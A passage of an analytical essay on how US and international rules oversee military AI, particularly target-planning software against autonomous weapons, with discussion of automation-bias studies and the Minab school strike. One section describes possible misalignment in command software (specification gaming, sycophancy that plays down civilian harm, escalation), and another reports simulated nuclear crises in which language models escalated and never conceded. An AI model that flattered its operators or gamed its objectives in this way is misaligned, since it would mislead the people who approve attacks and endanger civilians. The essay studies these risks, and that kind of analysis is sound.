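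A memo on counter-drone equipment shows more clearly how the department uses the distinction between weapons and other equipment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals. According to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy by 10 November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.) A passive sensor can provide the data used to aim a gun, so it should count as related equipment if anything does. The memo covers only one kind of equipment, and it concerns legal and safety review, not Directive 3000.09. Still,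 officials who exempt a sensor beside a gun from extensive review would probably not impose a stricter review on a planning program hundreds of miles away.

The distinction may become harder to maintain. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what American forces attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes present practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and envisions future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems." If a headquarters program sent its choice of target straight to a missile battery and an officer could only watch and intervene, the program and battery together would select and engage targets without further human input. The combination would meet the directive's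 definition of an autonomous weapon system, so removing the human decision would bring the program under the directive. The combined system would then need senior approval unless an exemption applied.

### The talks in Geneva

The international discussions on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. A group of governmental experts, made up of diplomats and military and legal advisers, conducts the discussions. The group met for 30 days in total from 2024 to 2026, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

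The expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) changed its working draft several times. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counted if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also recommended limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could make on its own.

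States argued at length over two words in the definition, "lethal" and "identify." In September 2025, many delegations wanted to drop "lethal," including New Zealand, Brazil, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. They reasoned that killing is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon, and that the law of war doesn't distinguish between lethal and non-lethal weapons. States had also disagreed for some time about whether identification should be one of the defining functions, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, though agreement on including it began to emerge in March 2026.

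Including identification narrows the definition, as adding any function would, because a system has to perform all of the functions to be covered. Much targeting software identifies targets, but a program that identifies a rocket launcher and then waits for an officer to select it performs only one of the three functions, so the definition does not cover it.

### The definition agreed in September 2026

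The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together." The combination must be able to carry out a deadly attack, from identifying and selecting the target to engaging it, without a human operator intervening.

The wording no longer includes "functionally integrated," a change the legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks matters. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, and the old wording would have left the station out. But they could be described as "operating together." Sari also describes a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, another computer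 confirms it, and whichever weapon is best placed attacks it. Different machines might fill these roles an hour later, so nobody could state in advance which combination was the autonomous weapon. On a literal reading, many sensors and programs might count as components because they were *capable* of contributing to an attack.

The chair held that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari's reading is possible but stretches the text, because "capable" describes the combination as a whole and not each part. Linking a weather station to a battery does not make the station capable of selecting targets. His reading is more plausible for the network, where a headquarters program might select a target and pass it to a weapon. The definition seems to work rather well for that arrangement, since it includes the program wherever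 its computer is.

The definition in the agreed text leaves out software whose output a person has to approve. If an officer reads a list of targets and orders each attack, a human being has intervened, and the definition does not distinguish between an officer who took an hour and one who took four seconds. The American directive has the same gap, although diplomats and Pentagon officials reached it separately and use different words.

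Applying the Geneva definition to the four systems gives somewhat different results. The undersea mine appears to meet the definition because it can identify, select and attack a ship with its crew aboard. The December draft mentioned possibly excluding certain types of systems, but the definition has no exclusion for mines like the one in the Pentagon's list. An unarmed surveillance drone is covered only if it operates together with a weapon and no one intervenes. A program that ranks targets for a staff is not covered. An automated cyber response would seldom qualify because it would have to count as a weapon and cause loss of life, although shutting down a hospital's computers could conceivably cause deaths.

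The focus on weapons can also keep a safeguard from applying where it is most useful. The December draft recommended measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, but only for autonomous weapons. Once active, an autonomous weapon gives a person little output to accept or reject. Automation bias is a more obvious danger for an officer working through a ranked list, but the draft did not cover the software that produces such lists.

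### What the 2026 meetings decided

The September report was a compromise that weakened the draft. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Of the deleted items, those four qualities would have been the easiest to apply to software of any kind. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations because it affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment.

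Governments disagree even about what that affirmation means. Turkey said for the record that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. A week after the report's adoption, at a meeting to prepare for the November review conference, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that each state should decide on its own methods of control. Austria replied that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Both statements are in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

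States that oppose a treaty still help to write the elements of one. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) offers an explanation that fits their behavior. If the expert group had failed, supporters of a treaty would have had a stronger case for moving the subject to another forum, where a single government could not block them. Agreement kept the discussion inside the convention. Russia's statement in September supports this explanation, since its delegate called discussion anywhere else counterproductive.

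The review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

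Support for binding rules was broad but not sufficient. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55 percent). Around 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations, but resolutions adopted by a majority there are not binding.

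There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, and there may be none after 2028. This complicates the claim that strict international rules cover weapons but not command software. Autonomous weapons have received years of expert attention in Geneva and a detailed set of proposals. The ICRC's proposals, in a working paper from August (ICRC 2026), also concentrate on weapons. Its main additions would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. The general law of war applies to an attack whether an autonomous weapon or a staff using a planning program selected the target.

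### Legal reviews of new weapons

One existing rule might cover software more directly. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare." The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policies. One of these, Directive 3000.09, requires a legal review of the weapons it covers.

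A planning program is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. Whether it is a "means or method of warfare" is disputed, and the treaty defines neither term. Lawyers generally use "means" for weapons and the systems through which forces use them, and "method" for the way forces fight, as in a siege or a bombing campaign.

The argument for reviewing targeting software is that it affects how a staff chooses targets. If a program determines which buildings the staff considers, which evidence the staff sees and in what order, it shapes the part of the attack in which the law requires the staff to distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions. A state that reviewed every bomb could still adopt a way of choosing targets that regularly leads to unlawful attacks. On this view, using software to produce target lists on a large scale is a new method of warfare even if the bombs are old.

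However, a broad reading of the rules has no obvious stopping point. Binoculars, maps, radios and fuel trucks all contribute to attacks, and nobody thinks that lawyers must approve each new model. A recommendation harms no one until a person acts on it, and that person already has a duty to obey the law. Planning software is also harder to review than a weapon. A reviewer can examine what a shell does when it explodes, but a general planning program may be used for evacuations one day and air strikes the next, and its developers may update it in between.

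Some software is much closer to the decision to attack than binoculars are, so the objection about binoculars is fair but does not settle the question. A sensible test would be whether a tool is meant specifically for choosing targets and whether forces would rely on its output to choose them. A program that nominates people or buildings for attack passes this test, while a weather station fails it and a mapping program probably does too. Sari's concern about the Geneva definition also supports such a test. He observes that treating sensors and programs as components of a weapon system could make an Article 36 review mandatory for them, and that it is unclear whether governments intended this.

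If lawyers did review such a program, they would have to examine more than the code. Suppose it nominates 200 buildings a day, and 4 percent of them, or eight, are civilian buildings nominated by mistake. The program is useful if the staff catch all eight, but if they catch only six, they will attack two civilian buildings a day, or 60 in a month. The program is identical in both cases, so a review of the software alone could not show whether its use would be lawful. The reviewer would also need to know how many people check the list, how long they have, and what evidence they can see. This may help explain why governments find it easier to review bombs, and it is a reason to review software and staff procedures together.

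The December draft in Geneva recommended a new legal review whenever a change significantly affected how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The same principle would suit a target-ranking program, where new training data could change the list more than a new version of the code. But the draft recommended legal reviews only for autonomous weapons.

### How strict the strictest rules are

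The strictest formal rules apply to autonomy in motion, but only to a small group of autonomous weapons. No part of Directive 3000.09 clearly covers a program that advises a staff, the directive excludes cyber software, and the Geneva definition doesn't cover systems in which a person intervenes. But most armed systems don't need senior Pentagon approval either, and an unmanned vehicle without a weapon falls outside the directive, like a planning program.

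It is also uncertain how much the senior approval process does in practice. A 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Secret programs may have gone through the process, and it may have discouraged the armed services from proposing autonomous weapons. But if officials have rarely or never used it, most autonomous weapons have not gone through it, just as command software has not.

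The difference in openness is easier to establish. Anyone can read Directive 3000.09 on a Pentagon website, and lawyers and campaigners have argued about its definitions since 2012. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers the choice of targets by any means, including with software that only advises. It is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

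## Whether human approval justifies lighter scrutiny

Directive 3000.09 is less strict about weapons that need a person to choose each target, and the Geneva definition excludes them. That is reasonable if people reliably stop bad recommendations. The third premise is that they don't do so reliably enough to justify exempting advisory software from the strict rules.

### The case for lighter rules

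One argument against legal reviews of planning software is that a recommendation harms no one until a person acts on it. The same argument supports lighter rules in general. If a program recommends a school as a target, the officer, the commander and the missile crew can each refuse, but once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody left who can.

Better information can also save lives. Armed forces attacked the wrong buildings long before they had planning software, and a program that compared this week's imagery with last year's might detect a new playground. A review that kept such a program out of use for two years would also have victims, though nobody could identify them. Senior officials also have limited time, and if they had to approve every update to a planning tool, they would have less time for reviewing weapons.

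People can cause a disaster by ignoring a machine as well as by obeying one. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to faulty automated identification and partly to the crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings.

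### Direct and indirect harm

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two kinds of system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publication. They observe that an autonomous weapon works only while forces are carrying out the mission. Decision-support software can work in every phase of targeting, although they consider its use in setting goals more an aspiration than a reality.

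An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it. The same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it, which favors lighter rules for the software. But the software's use across many phases of an operation does not favor lighter rules, because a mistake made while staff are drawing up a target list can look like an established fact by the time a crew receives the mission.

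Blanchard and Bruun also point out that this software is meant to simplify a confusing battlefield by filtering it down to what its designers thought relevant, so it can mislead people without malfunctioning. Because it speeds up decisions, forces can make more attacks before better information arrives. In the worst case, they argue, operators approve recommendations so passively that the software becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon. The Patriot shows how small the technical difference can be. In one mode, an operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and in the other, the system fires by itself.

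The comparison draws on published literature and expert interviews. It explains how human approval could become a formality, but it can't be used to estimate how often people accept bad advice.

### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten more aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst," described either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

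People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The researchers had expected automation bias to be worst among people who knew a little about AI, and the results roughly matched that expectation. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

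Participants who switched were not necessarily misled, though, because the advice was often right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen. Those who got all five right switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

The newer study used the same task and gives the best evidence against the third premise. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared only the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent.

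Those percentages are low partly because they are shares of all the trials, including those in which the AI's advice was correct. The study's statistical model covers only trials in which the AI was wrong. In those trials, the estimated chance of following the bad advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex.

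Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make needless distrust far more common than blind trust. This figure may be too high. They say they selected only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their count of 1,592 trials for the civilians is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). If the count includes rounds in which people already agreed with the AI, some of the "rejections" came from people who had no reason to change their answer. Bad advice would also have led people to abandon a larger share of correct answers than the model suggests, because it cannot mislead someone who is already wrong.

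A headquarters differs from the experiment in ways that mostly make checking harder:

- Participants studied the aircraft and committed themselves to an answer before they saw any advice. An analyst working through a target list usually sees the recommendation first.
- They could check the advice by looking at one picture. A nominated target may rest on intercepted calls, satellite images and a database entry that somebody else wrote.
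- The advice was wrong so often that alert people would learn to doubt it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.
- The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It could not measure omission, in which people miss something because no alert told them to look.

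However, officers choosing real targets may be more careful than cadets answering a survey for a little course credit, because they have far more at stake. The cadets' training may have helped too, but the study can't prove it, because the cadets also did much better in practice (77 percent correct, against 52 percent) and took the survey three years later, when more people had used AI.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent of the time when it was not. Trusting tested sources more is sensible, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. This is a problem for replacing testing with human approval, because officers who place more trust in well-tested software depend on someone having actually tested it.

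### Too many targets to check

In an invented example, a program proposes 1,000 targets and ten analysts have one hour to check them. Each target gets 36 seconds of one analyst's time, the same as each mission got when ten planners had to produce an air plan in an hour. In that time an analyst can read a summary and look at a picture, but can hardly find out whether the building has changed hands since someone last described it.

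Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes. The analysts can then check 60 targets and must approve the other 940 without a proper check. If 50 of the 1,000 are mistakes and the analysts choose their 60 at random, they would find about three on average. They would do better if the program marked its least certain proposals, but only if mistakes were more common among them. Checking all 1,000 properly would take the same ten people almost 17 hours.

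The pressure illustrated by these made-up numbers is real. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had relied on more than 2,000. Much of the work that disappeared was presumably clerical, but some of those 2,000 people must also have noticed mistakes.

The best-known report of hurried approval came in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said they knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants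 or to predict who was one, and described its software as a tool for analysts.

Kahn and colleagues think the account of decisions made in seconds was "likely incorrect." Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the reviewers may not have shown automation bias. But approval would still have been a poor safeguard, because a reviewer who faithfully applies a low threshold will approve many doubtful names.

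### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

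Suspicion soon fell on Maven, which had reportedly generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target.

Former officials gave Semafor a different explanation (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The base was probably on a list that people had built up over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have rechecked the list a day or two before the attack. An internet search would have turned up the school, so on this account more AI might have prevented the strike.

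According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, so the error remained. American doctrine includes a further check on the intelligence behind a target, but the check is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

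The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Officials familiar with the findings told Bloomberg that they included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said in general terms that people have final authority over what to attack and when. The Decoder reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, pointed to its analysts' thorough work and did not directly address the flaws.

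No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. If Cooper's description applies to this strike, people approved it after several chances to notice the mistake. That is strong evidence against relying on approval, but weak evidence that AI is more dangerous than older methods. A strict review of Maven's algorithms might have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the data.

### What the software settles before anyone approves

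Software can influence a decision by discarding options, ranking the rest and attaching figures to each one. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example that includes all three. A program combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, a list of sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to attack it. When the target is about to move, the program offers a new option using an aircraft already in the area, warns that the aircraft's bomb has a larger blast, and raises the estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the risk of losing the target.

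In this example the people make a real decision, and the program helps by warning them about the bomb. But they are weighing a casualty estimate they did not calculate. Suppose the commander will accept no more than five expected civilian deaths, and the program estimates four when the best available evidence points to nine. The commander applies the limit correctly and approves the attack. To find the mistake, someone would have to estimate the harm again from the original intelligence, which is the work the program was meant to save.

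A confidence level can mislead even when it is accurate. A program might report 92 percent confidence that an object is a rocket launcher without checking whether a family is sheltering beside it. A tired reader could easily take the figure as a 92 percent chance that the attack is justified.

Software can also write the justification for its own recommendation. According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts with a well-written draft has to look for omissions, which are harder to catch than errors in the text.

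Commanders have always depended on other people's selections, but they can question junior officers and learn whom to trust, and different officers make different mistakes. A program installed in every command makes the same mistake in all of them. But testers who find the mistake once can fix it everywhere.

### When the software has the wrong aim

So far the errors have been honest ones, in the sense that the software was trying to do what its users wanted and got something wrong. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that differ from those its operators intended. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe four forms that could affect command software:

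- **Specification gaming.** Developers reward something slightly different from what they want. A program rewarded for confirmed targets might favor unimportant ones that are easy to confirm.
- **Goals that generalize badly.** A program learns a suitable goal in training that fails elsewhere. One rewarded for following existing doctrine might perform poorly against guerrillas who fight in unfamiliar ways.
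- **Flattery of the operator,** which researchers call sycophancy. A program might play down civilian harm when an accurate estimate would get in the way of the mission.
- **Escalation.** A program might recommend attacks that make tactical sense and ignore their political consequences.

Approving items one at a time is a poor way to catch the first of these because each target can look sound while the list as a whole is wrong, as with an air plan that uses up next week's munitions. Flattery is worse because it works on the person who is supposed to do the checking, and commanders are least likely to send back an estimate they hoped for.

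Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models and that the failures could plausibly occur in military use, but they cite no case from fielded command software. Some of the failures have also occurred in human organizations, where staffs have inflated body counts and told generals what they wanted to hear. Even so, the experimental evidence matters more now that armed forces are building general-purpose language models into planning tools.

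### Simulated nuclear crises

The evidence on escalation comes mainly from games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the two sides moved simultaneously. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of them in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme.

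The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column may include outcomes the models did not choose, because the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to this rule, although some of his footnotes describe them as choices. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. More strikingly, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

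Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A planner that is cautious in an unhurried test could therefore behave very differently in a crisis. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

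These games are weak evidence about what a headquarters would do with a language model. The models played leaders, with no one to approve or refuse their moves, whereas a planning tool gives advice. All the players were models, so we don't know what people would have done under the same rules. Every game produced a winner, which may have rewarded aggression, and the nuclear attacks were simulated, so nobody died. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues included human national security experts, and by Payne's account the models in it were significantly more aggressive than the people. Small changes in how the researchers presented the scenario also had large effects on the models, which is reason to doubt that any one result will carry over to real planning.

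The models' written reasoning may matter more for human approval than their moves do. GPT-5.2 described one nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets" just before the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. An officer reading either passage might have found it thoughtful and reassuring. A written explanation can help a reviewer find a bad assumption, but its tone doesn't show whether the recommendation is safe.

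### A misaligned planner and a misaligned weapon

Whether planning software deserves lighter rules than autonomous weapons depends partly on which would do more damage with the wrong goals. A planner might favor easily confirmed targets over important ones and sometimes treat weak evidence as confirmation. A drone might have learned to attack any large vehicle when its makers wanted it to attack tanks.

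The planner has the greater reach, since it can affect every mission in a campaign, while the drone can attack only what it finds in its area. A hypothetical example shows how this reach can offset the benefit of human approval. A drone with four missiles that selects the wrong target every time makes four wrongful attacks. A planner that proposes 1,000 targets a day, 2 percent of them wrong, also causes four wrongful attacks a day if reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 4). Despite its much lower error rate and human review, the planner does the same harm as the drone on the first day and can repeat it on the second. The comparison changes if the armed forces buy 500 drones with the same software, because they would all share any flaw in it.

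The drone can destroy a bus within seconds of mistaking it for a tank, while a bad recommendation usually hurts no one until it has gone through a staff, an order has been given and an aircraft has flown. This difference in speed is the strongest reason for treating weapons more strictly. It carries less weight when a headquarters approves hundreds of attacks in an hour, since they may all be over before the first damage report arrives.

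If a drone hits a bus, people nearby can easily see the mistake, though a drone that has lost its radio link may not report it to anyone. A planning program's bias might become apparent only when someone compared a month of its targets with what the commander had asked for. In principle, the planning program should be easier to investigate, because a headquarters can keep every list, estimate and approval and rerun the program on the same data, whereas a drone that explodes on its target may destroy its records. But the headquarters' records help only if someone has the time and authority to examine them.

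The planner is technically simple to stop, because an administrator can switch it off. A drone that has lost contact may be impossible to recall, although it will eventually run out of fuel or missiles. In practice, however, a headquarters could find it harder to do without the planner than without the drone. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to software can lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. A headquarters that has replaced 2,000 people with 20 can't bring the others back in the middle of a war, so its commander may prefer a suspect plan to none.

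The drone is therefore more dangerous in the short term, and its users have fewer chances to prevent a particular attack. The planner is more dangerous when its bias is subtle, its use is widespread and its users are in a hurry. Anyone who argues for lighter rules by considering only a single attack will always favor the planner, because that comparison leaves out the number of attacks.

### When approval is enough

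The third premise holds for software that proposes targets faster than people can check them. Approval then filters out some mistakes, probably the obvious ones, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a bad estimate or a systematic bias. This conclusion is based on arithmetic, the conditions of the experiments, and at least one strike that people approved despite available evidence that the target was a school. No published experiment has measured how often experienced officers accept wrong targets from the software they use on the job.

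The premise is much weaker for slower work. A logistics staff can catch many errors in a software-generated supply plan if it has two days to study the plan, its own figures to check it against and the right to reject it. The cadets' results also suggest that suitable people can resist bad advice when they can check it. Human approval may well justify lighter rules for such a system. But that justification depends on the staff's time, evidence and freedom to refuse, all of which can disappear during a war even if the software and the approval button stay the same.

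## Oversight that reaches command software, and proposals for more

The fourth premise is that no other oversight makes up for what the weapons rules leave out. Many other rules and declarations mention military AI, but they can close this gap only if they are binding, they cover software that advises a headquarters, and someone outside the program checks compliance.

### Rules inside the Pentagon

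The broadest rules are the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, roughly, that people can detect unintended behavior in a system and switch it off. The principles apply both in and outside combat, so they cover planning tools as fully as missiles. They bind the department's staff as policy, but they are only a few sentences long and set no threshold for compliance. Directive 3000.09 builds them into the design and review of weapons. Planning tools have no equivalent review, so their builders and users presumably judge compliance themselves.

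Testing guidance is more concrete. In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including those that are not weapons. In operational testing, typical users try a system under realistic conditions, so a test of planning software could show how often a tired staff accepts a bad target. But the office can test only what it has the people and money for, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

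The department's AI strategy of January 2026 favors speed, so an officer who wants three more months of testing has to argue against it. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says Hegseth called for adopting AI at "wartime speed." The group concludes that the department now considers moving slowly worse than fielding AI before settling questions of safety and oversight.

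### What Congress has already required

Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Defense Secretary to create a team from several offices to assess AI models. The team's job is to develop a department-wide assessment framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, reports that the framework must include testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles."

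The deadlines are generous. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists June 2026 as the deadline for creating the team and June 2027 for the framework. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the department then has until 2028 to assess its major AI systems and brief Congress, and the team ends by 2030.

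Section 1533 is the best evidence against the fourth premise because it applies to AI models in general, not only to weapons, and so could cover a language model inside Maven. But American forces used Maven in a war more than a year before the framework is due. The department's chief digital and AI officer, who leads the team, is also responsible for spreading AI through the department. The process seems to end in a briefing, without giving anyone the power to stop a system that performs badly.

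Assessing a model is also different from assessing how it is used. A good score for the model would not have corrected the outdated record behind the strike on the school in Minab.

Other parts of the act apply to planning software. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for military AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the secretary grants a waiver. These sections help protect the software from enemies, but they don't protect users from the software's ordinary mistakes.

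Lawfare reports that section 1061 increases Congress's oversight of how the department uses autonomous weapons, including the department's legal analysis. None of the sections Lawfare lists gives Congress the legal analysis behind a targeting program. But the act requires every intelligence agency to track whether its AI is effective and lawful, among other qualities. This duty applies to an early stage of targeting because one of those agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency, runs the main target database.

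American nuclear weapons policy expressly extends human control to advice. In 2024 guidance, the Pentagon promised a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions (Erskine and Miller, 2026, *Computer says, “war”*). This covers software that warns of incoming missiles, because such warnings help inform those decisions. But the guidance does not specify what the human has to do, so an officer who passes on a warning without checking it might satisfy the wording. Congress endorsed human control in its fiscal 2025 defense authorization act, but as a statement of policy, not a prohibition.

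Even binding laws work only if the executive branch carries them out. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has responded to recent statutes by rejecting Congress's authority to limit its power or by refusing outright to follow its directions. Congress can respond by withholding money or holding hearings, but it can't run the assessments itself. It may also find it harder to get information from companies. An executive order issued in November requires federal contractors to alert the White House to any questions they receive from Congress, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter, *Banner Brief*.

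### The bills of 2026

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft authorization act for fiscal 2027. It was the committee's first attempt to regulate the subject, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), argues that "speed must be matched with care."

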